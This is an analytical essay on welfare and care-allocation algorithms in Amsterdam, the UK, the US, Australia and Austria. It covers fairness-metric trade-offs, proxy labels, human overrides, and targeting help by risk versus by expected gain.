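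Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It measured fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch citizenship.

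To correct the model, the designers reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. After retraining, the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

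The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, had already told the city in March 2022 to abandon the model. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. This is the base-rate objection, although the city was also looking for errors other than fraud, which are more common.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at picking applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible city official, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent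 about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which fits the mismatch between the training data and real applications. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications leave fairly few wrongly flagged people in each group. The reweighting may also have suited the earlier applications better than the new ones. A fairness measure is itself a proxy, and the city had kept the version of the model that scored well on it in one set of data. An option chosen for its good result on a noisy measure is likely to do less well the next time it is measured.

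Amsterdam defended the system by saying that nobody would lose benefits because of a score. Its public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes three further steps: one employee checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating, another investigates, and a third makes the decision. Members of the project team wanted about another year of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, has pointed out that ending the pilot also meant choosing to return to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected.

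Smart Check's label was doubtful from the start because "investigation-worthy" partly reflected what past staff had found suspicious. The threshold was a design error. Nothing suggests that applicants had learned to game the model, and the pilot was too short for them to do so. The pilot worked well as an experiment because the city defined success, measured it and stopped.

### Why fairness measures conflict

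Amsterdam could have chosen a different measure of fairness and reached a different verdict on the same model. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version, before the reweighting:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
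| Wrongly flagged, out of those who should not have been flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be mistaken. All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. An innocent applicant will probably care most about the third, while an investigator reviewing flagged files will notice the fourth.

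The measures diverge because the two groups have different base rates. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data were investigation-worthy, against 60% of the others. In a simpler, invented example, two groups each have 1,000 claimants, with 100 wrong claims in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, a model catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 10% of correct ones. It makes 80 correct flags and 90 false ones in the first group, so 47% of its flags are right. In the second, it makes 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 67% are right. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong claim in the first group, even though innocent people in both groups face the same 10% risk of being flagged.

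The agency might try to make flags equally reliable in both groups. If the model still catches 80 wrong claims in the first group, it can make only 40 false flags there if 67% of all its flags are to be right. But 40 out of 900 innocent claimants is 4.4%, so an innocent person in the second group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the first. Unless both groups have the same rate of wrong claims or the model is perfect, it can't catch the same share of wrong claims in each group, flag the same share of innocent people and have equally reliable flags.

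The measures of bias can't all be equal across groups at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports' comparison to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another, is therefore slightly too strong. Reweighting adds no information about applicants, so it mostly moves errors from one group to another. In Amsterdam, it narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in false discovery rates. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested.

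The choice is even harder because the base rates come from the label. Amsterdam's data covered only people whom someone had decided to investigate. If caseworkers had sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, as their record of false flags suggests they may have, those investigations would have found fewer problems, and Dutch applicants would look more honest in the training data than they were. An agency that accepts a higher rate of flags for one group because that group's base rate is higher may be relying on its own past habits in choosing whom to investigate.

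### The British models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a trained model since 2021–22 to assess requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan to cover bills until the first regular payment. After the department moved applications online, auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The model now scores each request before payment and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them.

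It is unclear what the model has learned to find. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department trained it on historical claimant data and past fraud referrals, and that it flags claims that could contain "fraud and error". A referral records only a suspicion, and an error can be innocent. The department's statisticians divide incorrect payments into fraud, claimant error and official error, and the Department for Work and Pensions' *Background information and methodology note* stresses that their estimates do not measure proven fraud. If the label is "this payment was wrong", then a person who misread a question, or whom an official underpaid or overpaid by mistake, counts as a correct flag. A model trained on such a label will probably give high scores to people whose hours, rent or households change often, since each change is another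 chance for someone to make a mistake.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis by the department found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes the department's fuller assessment, from July 2025. The model was more likely to refer people who were not UK nationals, but employees rejected the same proportion of referred requests from UK nationals and others. For claimants aged 35 and over, the model made more referrals and fewer of them were correct. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

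The model fails Amsterdam's standard on nationality. It refers a larger share of foreign nationals, and the same proportion of referrals turn out to be wrong in both groups, so a larger share of all foreign nationals are wrongly referred. It does pass a different test, which is whether referrals are equally likely to be wrong for each group. The result for older claimants is worse because the model fails both tests. Each finding also assumes that the employee's decision was right, although the employee knew that the model had flagged the request. For most other characteristics, including race, the department lacks the data to test for bias.

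In its defence, the department says that people always make the final decision and that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk. If the comparison is with random checks and 3% of requests are fraudulent, 9% of the model's flags are right, or about ten false flags for each correct one. The department told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. Its wider set of controls has prevented much more. The model's figures don't count the people it flagged whom an employee then approved. Even a brief delay can hurt them, because an advance is for people who are short of money now.

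The Department for Work and Pensions is also testing a model in a larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews. The programme began in 2022 and checks existing Universal Credit claims for what the department's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) calls "incorrectness". Reviewers had looked at more than a million claims by March 2025. In December 2024, a minister said that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose claims for review, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to choose them. The department said that staff would make all decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

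Four weeks earlier, another minister had told Parliament that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with the test, because a review is officially a check on accuracy. But a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements may not notice the difference between a review and a fraud investigation. In the same answer, the minister put benefit fraud at 2.2%.

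The Department for Work and Pensions reasonably argues in *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments* that reviews help claimants as well as taxpayers, because an overpayment that nobody notices becomes a debt. If the goal is to pay people the right amount, "incorrect" is a sensible label, since an official's mistake needs correcting as much as a lie does. But it is the wrong proxy for catching dishonest people, and using the scores to decide whom to suspect would be misuse.

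The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, a smaller share than the department had expected. Reviewers therefore found nothing wrong in four out of five cases, even without a model choosing them. If the new model raises that 20% benchmark by finding more fraud, fewer honest people will be reviewed for each fraud uncovered. But it could raise the figure just as much by selecting more people with complicated claims, and the department won't be able to tell which has happened unless it counts fraud, claimants' mistakes and its own mistakes separately.

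## Can a formula decide how much care a person needs?

An agency checking a benefit claim can usually look for a fact, such as what the claimant earned. The need for care is harder to establish because no record holds the number of hours of help a frail person needs, and two good nurses may disagree about it. A formula for care has to rank people by need and then convert each rank into hours or money. The ranking can be wrong because the formula measures the wrong thing, and the conversion can make a budget decision look like a fact about the person.

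### Health spending in place of health

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals buy software to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these products at a large teaching hospital. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the next year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration.

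The researchers had the scores and the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, so they could compare the proxy with a separate measure of health. At the cut-off for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

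The software predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor who checked the predictions only against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. People who can't get time off work, live far from a clinic or distrust doctors receive less treatment, and doctors may also offer them less. A model trained on spending therefore gives these patients low scores, as if they were healthier.

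To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the label:

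| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all chronic illnesses found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 14.8% |

Total cost is a doubtful label even if a hospital runs the programme to save money, because the programme can save money only on care that it prevents. The count of illnesses is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it probably still understates the needs of people who seldom see a doctor.

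Total cost was a wrong proxy for need from the start, even without anyone gaming it. The hospital was open about having a limited number of places, so the software wasn't concealing a lack of money. A better label changed who got those places but didn't add any.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. The rule concerns discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, so it would not apply to a bad proxy that harms patients in every group equally.

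### Too little money or the wrong measure

Suppose a council has 80 hours of home help a week for four people, who need 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours. They need 100 hours in total, so the council cuts everyone by a fifth and gives them 8, 16, 24 and 32. If it tells the person who needs 30 hours that she needs 30 and will get 24, it has rationed honestly, but if it tells her she was assessed as needing 24, it has presented its own shortage of hours as a fact about her needs.

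A neighbouring council has the same 80 hours and four residents with the same needs, but its questionnaire misses dementia. It gives the first three residents the full 10, 20 and 30 hours they need, but gives only 20 to the fourth, who has dementia and needs 40. Both councils give 80 hours in total, so the totals alone don't show the difference.

If each council had enough money for 100 hours of care, the first could meet everyone's needs by scaling up its awards. If the second scaled up in the same way, it would give its residents 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 25 hours. The person with dementia would still be 15 hours short, while the others would have more than they needed.

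The distinction also affects what an override can achieve. If a nurse in the first council raises one person from 24 hours to 30, the extra six hours must come from other people who are already short by the same proportion. In the second council, an override could move help to the one person whose needs the formula had underestimated.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for nursing, personal care and household help for older people. An assessor meets the applicant and fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Depending on the answers, the assessor may also use one or more of 11 established clinical tests of things such as memory, mobility, continence and depression. One algorithm then places the person in a funding class. At launch, ongoing support had eight classes, worth from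 about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm assigns the priority that determines how long the person waits for the money.

The classification algorithm takes three things into account, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law:

- what the person can do without help;
- how well their existing support already meets their needs;
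- "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out how the algorithm handles the first two. It handles the compounding factors with regression equations, whose weights come from data, but the rules don't state these equations. An official wrote in October 2025 that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. That is true of the technique, but an applicant with only the rules could not have worked out their own result.

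The tool came from a 2021 royal commission's recommendation that aged care use a single assessment process. In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data was fit for building a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the model itself. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding decisions, possibly with a person still making the final one. Its remit did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It advised running such systems for a period with no money depending on them.

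Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors used the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of assessments each (at most about 660), probably because most people did not meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests until the department reminded them partway through. Although a sample of 22,002 is large for the average applicant, it can include few people with the same unusual combination of problems, and these people are also the most likely to need a high class.

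### Why assessors cannot change the result

Just before the launch, the department told assessment organisations that their staff had to accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. Assessors could still override it to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move someone from class 3 to class 4. The department said it would monitor how they used the override button.

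The department gave a legal reason. The Aged Care Act 2024 requires officials to set a person's class by the criteria in the rules, and the department reads those criteria as allowing only the class that the algorithm produces. An official still signs each decision but has no discretion. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Scarr (2026) objected that the rules do not mention overrides. He sat on the committee that scrutinised the rules, and said there had been no suggestion in committee that guidelines would stop assessors changing a result.

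Robodebt was unlawful because averaged income was not the legal test, but in aged care the government has written the formula into the law as the test. If an assessor answers every question correctly, the result is lawful even if every clinician who knows the applicant thinks it is too low. On this reading, only a wrong answer on the form counts as a mistake. The department has blamed assessors for inappropriate results. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent MP Monique Ryan said the department had "missed the point".

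The department's main argument for the policy is that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is a serious argument when money is short, because a generous assessor leaves less for other applicants. But the algorithm can make only the last step consistent, when the assessor's answers are turned into a funding class. Two assessors may still disagree about whether a man can wash himself safely, and their different answers can put him in different classes. A formula can also be consistently wrong, as the American hospital software was when it treated patients with the same predicted costs alike even though their needs differed.

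### How often is the tool wrong?

The department says it used 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to refine the algorithm. But Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing established that the department never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. These accounts may both be true, because thousands of completed questionnaires can show that the questions work without showing whether the algorithm does. To test the algorithm, someone would have to compare its results with independent judgements of need, or follow people afterwards to see whether the funding was enough.

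Critics have mostly offered individual cases. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that the industry body Ageing Australia says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that applicants can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days, and that about 800 have sought a review. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and a further 102 requests had no legal standing.

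Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions that they either upheld or altered. This can't be the error rate for all applicants, because people who think their result is fair have no reason to ask for a review. It does suggest that complaints are often justified. But if reviewers have to apply the same rules as everyone else, they can correct wrong answers on the form but not a formula that gives too little weight to correct answers. The failure that the critics allege might then not show up in the figures.

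An article in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has an error rate and that the tool compounds these errors by combining the tests. Whether it does depends on how it combines them. If it adds up many scores with independent errors, some of the errors will cancel out. If it applies a series of cut-offs, one wrong answer can push a person into a lower class. The article's stronger objection is that nobody has studied how well the assessments predict the services people later need.

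Motor neurone disease is the clearest example of what the tool might miss. It can take away a person's ability to walk, speak and swallow within months. An assessment of what someone can do today will understate what they need by the time the money arrives, and the error grows with the wait. MND Australia, a charity for people with the disease, reports that the society for specialists in geriatric medicine considers the algorithm not clinically robust. In June 2026 the government introduced rules giving people with the disease priority access, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Because the rules cover only that diagnosis, other people who decline quickly still depend on the general formula.

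### The Ombudsman and Parliament

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. It found that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. One called for plain explanations, a route to review, and published business rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

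The Ombudsman's finding of unreasonable administration concerns explanation, review and the lack of discretion, so it would stand even if the algorithm turned out to be accurate. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received the wrong result. However, the report gives reasons to doubt the department's evidence, because the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

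On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Senate had already passed a similar measure, a bill to restore the override, on 2 July 2026, according to *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) by the Australian Greens, one of the bill's sponsors. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. The bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing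 Labor Party has a majority.

*Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (Aged Care Insite, 2026) reports the government's objection that a broad discretion "would actually risk undermining fairness" and slow down access to care. The government prefers to let assessors refer exceptional cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who may change the result. It expects this narrower route to open in January 2027. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's broader recommendation.

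In late November, a Senate committee that spent a year examining the programme also sided with the critics. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their care. The government has promised an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

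### Does the Australian tool measure need or ration money?

Support at Home rations care, and much of the rationing happens through waiting times. By 30 June 2026, everyone with an urgent priority was receiving funding within a month, while people with a medium priority were waiting five to six months and those with a standard priority seven to eight. The waits had fallen, and the government was releasing tens of thousands of new places. In the Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery*, a Senate committee had called for an end to the rationing of care packages and counted more than 200,000 people waiting for a package or an assessment.

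A queue rations fairly openly, because people know that they are waiting. It is harder to tell whether the classes also ration money. The department defends standardisation partly by saying that funds are limited. That is a reason to share money consistently, but it doesn't show that class 3 meets the needs of the people in it. Critics suspect that the algorithm allocates systematically less than experts would. If they are right, the measure may miss certain needs, or the scale may have been set low to control spending.

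An experiment could help to separate these explanations. Experienced assessors would record the class they thought right for each person in a random sample of applicants before seeing the algorithm's result. If the two differed in both directions with no pattern, the likely cause would be noise, some of it from the assessors. If the algorithm's classes were lower for people with dementia but not for others, it would be mismeasuring need. If they were lower for nearly everyone by a similar amount, a tight budget would be the likelier explanation. Generous assessors could also produce that gap, so the researchers would have to check whether people in each class coped.

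The government's argument about fairness is strongest if the classes rank people correctly and the only problem is too little money. It is much weaker if the tool underestimates the needs of some groups, because the override would then correct an unfairness the formula created. The current evidence suggests that the tool mismeasures the needs of people with motor neurone disease, but nobody has shown how far the problem extends.

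### Arkansas's home-care hours

The US state of Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier, and the court case there exposed errors in the software. Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used judgement to set their weekly hours of care, up to a limit. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours. A nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but the software placed the person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

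Some people gained hours of care, but others lost many. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet. Her hours fell from 56 a week to 32 although her condition had not improved, and the nurse who entered her answers could not tell her why.

Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state and got its officials and experts to explain how the system worked. They learned that the company that installed the software had used a version that didn't account properly for diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, so it gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. These were programming mistakes rather than a flaw in the choice of proxy. Until the lawsuit, the people affected had no practical way to discover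 the mistakes, because the letters announcing the cuts did not explain the calculation.

In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. The following year a judge barred the state from using the algorithm because it had adopted the system without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The courts did not decide how many hours of care anyone needed. Arkansas later moved to a method in which nurses calculate hours by adding up standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing.

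Even a program without mistakes could not have settled how many hours of care each person should get. The groups come from a family of systems called Resource Utilization Groups, which researchers designed to sort people by the amount of care that similar people use. If one group typically uses twice as much care as another, their hours could be set at 40 and 20 or at 60 and 30, and somebody in government has to choose. Past use is also an imperfect proxy for need, for the same reason as past spending in the American hospital: people who went without care are recorded as having used little of it.

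Arkansas therefore had both problems. The coding errors led the state to mismeasure the needs of people with particular conditions, and the table of hours determined how much care everyone received. The state could defend the groups as scientific, but not the number of hours assigned to each. A person who received a letter cutting her hours could not tell whether the state considered her less disabled than before, had less money to spend, or had made a mistake.

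The errors in Arkansas show why the Ombudsman's question about reproducing results in Australia matters. A description of a formula can be accurate while the software does something else. Outside experts can catch this only if they can take a real person's answers, do the calculation themselves and compare their result with the software's.

### The planned budgets for disabled Australians

Australia is moving towards a similar method for its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Under 2024 changes to the law, an assessor will measure a person's support needs, and a separate method will convert the result into a budget. The agency that runs the scheme has chosen a structured interview called I-CAN for the assessment. Some people fear the computer-guided tools for generating budgets will amount to "robo-planning",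 according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*.

SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Senate was debating a further bill to change the scheme and was expected to pass it that week. The bill largely kept the cuts in the government's May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. The government is therefore designing a measure of individual need while also trying to slow the growth in total spending. The savings figure covers a package of reforms, however, so it does not show that the budget method itself will give people too little.

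I-CAN could measure support needs well and still lead to inadequate budgets, because the interview does not determine how much money goes with each level of need. The agency could base those amounts on the cost of the support that people at each level require, or it could divide up the total it is willing to spend. Either method would produce a precise figure for each person, but under the second, a participant's budget could fall when the government lowered its spending target, even if her interview answers stayed the same.

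## Does help do most good when it goes to the people with the highest risk scores?

Even a perfect measure of need would not show who would benefit from a particular service. Employment offices, schools and homelessness services often rank people by their risk of a bad outcome if they get no help, then offer help to those at the top of the list. This does the most good only if help makes the biggest difference to the people at highest risk.

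Suppose an employment office has 100 places on a training course and two groups of 100 jobseekers. In the first group, each person has an 80% risk of long-term unemployment, which the course would cut to 78%. In the second, the course would cut each person's risk from 50% to 30%. If the office ranks people by risk, it gives every place to the first group and prevents 2 cases of long-term unemployment, whereas ranking them by how much the course would reduce their risk gives every place to the second group and prevents 20. The risk scores in this example are already accurate, so a better model of risk would not help.

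A risk score estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help. The expected gain from help is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], where Y(1) is the outcome with help. Ranking people by risk and ranking them by gain give the same order whenever help removes the same share of everyone's risk. If the course removed a quarter of each person's risk, 80% would become 60% and 50% would become 37.5%, so the people at highest risk would gain most. In the example above, the course instead removes 2.5% of the 80% risk and 40% of the 50% risk.

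Help that works for nearly everybody does most good when it goes to the people at highest risk. Liu and colleagues describe a project in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless so that outreach workers can offer them cash. If the cash almost always prevents homelessness, an accurate prediction is enough to decide who should get it.

### Do the people at highest risk gain the most?

The United States has long profiled people who claim unemployment insurance, estimating how long they will stay on it and requiring those with high scores to attend employment services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 study of one such system, which scored claimants from 1 to 20. Its model predicted better than earlier ones in other states, but a claimant's predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much difference the services made.

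Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for the same link in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, an American job-training programme, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. The job-training trial showed no visible link.

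They then trained models to predict each person's gain and compared ranking by predicted gain with ranking by risk. Ranking by predicted gain was clearly better only in the Tennessee trial. Most of the other trials had too few people, or too little information about each, for the models to learn who would gain.

To see what better data might achieve, Sharma and Wilder let the gain-based ranking use people's actual results. It now beat risk-based ranking in all five trials. When they selectively deleted records to bias the estimates, it still did at least as well as risk-based ranking if every improvement counted equally. But this simulation probably overstates the advantage of ranking by gain. Actual results include luck, so some people were at the top of the list only because they had been lucky, which is the regressional version of Goodhart's law.

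The gain from help is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. An agency can learn about risk from records that predate a programme, but to learn about gain it must compare similar people who did and did not take part. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, point out that an employment office's records also reflect the other programmes its jobseekers have attended. They still argue that agencies should try to model the effects of their decisions, rather than judge a model on its accuracy alone.

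Good estimates help only if staff use them. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers could see which employment programme was likely to help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

### What if society owes most to the worst off?

The calculation that favours ranking by gain counts every prevented case equally. People who think a society owes most to its worst-off members can reject that assumption and accept a smaller total benefit. To favour the first group in the training example, they would have to value a prevented case there at least ten times as highly as one in the second. If the course cut the first group's risk from 80% to 70% instead, valuing it twice as highly would be enough.

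Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong this preference would have to be to justify ranking by risk in their trials. Where ranking by gain did better, a policymaker would typically have to value an improvement for someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as highly as the same improvement for someone at the 25th. When the estimates of gain were badly biased, a much weaker preference was sometimes enough.

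Some people would object to weighing the gains at all, because they think the worst off have a claim to help regardless of how much they improve. Sharma and Wilder accept that their method doesn't address this view. Liu and colleagues agree that there can be strong moral reasons to put the worst off first, but want agencies to state and debate those reasons openly.

A person may also gain little because of a flaw in the service. A course without childcare will do little for a single parent who has nobody to look after her children. If the office ranks people by gain, she will lose her place, even though providing childcare might be the better response.

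A high risk score doesn't prove that someone is badly off. A well-paid manager with large savings may face a long search for work, while a cleaner with debts may soon find another badly paid job. An agency that wants to help the worst off needs to check whether its risk score identifies them. If it wants to prevent the most unemployment, it needs to check whether the score identifies the people who gain from help.

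### Austria's jobseeker model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to concentrate its support on people with middling job prospects. From 2016 it developed a statistical model to calculate a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used age group, gender, country group, education, health problems, caring responsibilities, occupation, work history, the regional job market and time registered with the AMS, according to a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023).

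The model sorted jobseekers into three groups. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes what each would receive:

| Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|
| High | Help to find a job quickly |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to every service |
| Low | Access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training |

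This plan makes sense if people with good prospects will find work anyway and people with poor prospects will gain little from expensive training. It also differs from picking easy cases to meet a target, because the people most likely to find work would not have received the most support. But the model predicted only a person's chance of work, and two people with the same chance may respond differently to a course. To justify the plan, the AMS would have needed separate evidence that the middle group gained most.

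The model was also crude. It recorded only three levels of education and left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing. Advisers were supposed to ask about these in an interview and correct the result where necessary. The legal dispute was about whether the model was lawful, and did not settle how accurate it was.

One objection was that the predictions were biased by gender and citizenship, but even an accurate model could raise this concern. If employers discriminate against foreign women, an accurate model would predict a lower chance of work for them, and that prediction would become a reason to deny them expensive training.

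Austria's data protection authority objected that no law clearly authorised this kind of profiling, and that advisers with little time for each interview might simply adopt the computer's result. In August 2020 it banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day the AMS had planned to make it compulsory for advisers.

A federal court overturned the ban in December 2020, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court quashed that ruling three years later and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not consider the system a prohibited automated decision, because advisers had full authority to override it.

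By the time the AMS won in court, the ban had already forced it to delete its data and almost everything it had developed, a loss of about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. Because the AMS never made the system compulsory, there is no evidence of how it would have performed under pressure. The system was flawed from the start, because a person's chance of finding work is the wrong proxy for how much they would gain from training. Whether the state may legitimately withhold training because of a prediction is a separate question.

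### Wisconsin's dropout scores

In 2012, Wisconsin launched a system to predict which pupils would drop out, hoping to raise graduation rates among pupils its schools had served badly. Liu and colleagues report that an observational study by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues suggested the system had weak or no effects on pupils' success. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perdomo's team also found that such systems can deliver much of their value without predicting individual pupils' risk.

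An invented example shows how accurate individual scores can add little to choosing by school. Two schools have 100 pupils each. Without help, 40 pupils will drop out of the first school and 5 out of the second. The state can afford tutoring for 100 pupils. If it tutors everyone in the first school, it reaches 40 of the 45 future dropouts, so even perfect individual scores could help it reach only 5 more.

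A score can also look accurate without distinguishing between pupils in the same school. If a model in this example gave every pupil their school's dropout rate, its AUC would be 75%, about the same as the Allegheny tool's, even though every pupil in the first school would get the same score, whether or not they were in danger of dropping out.

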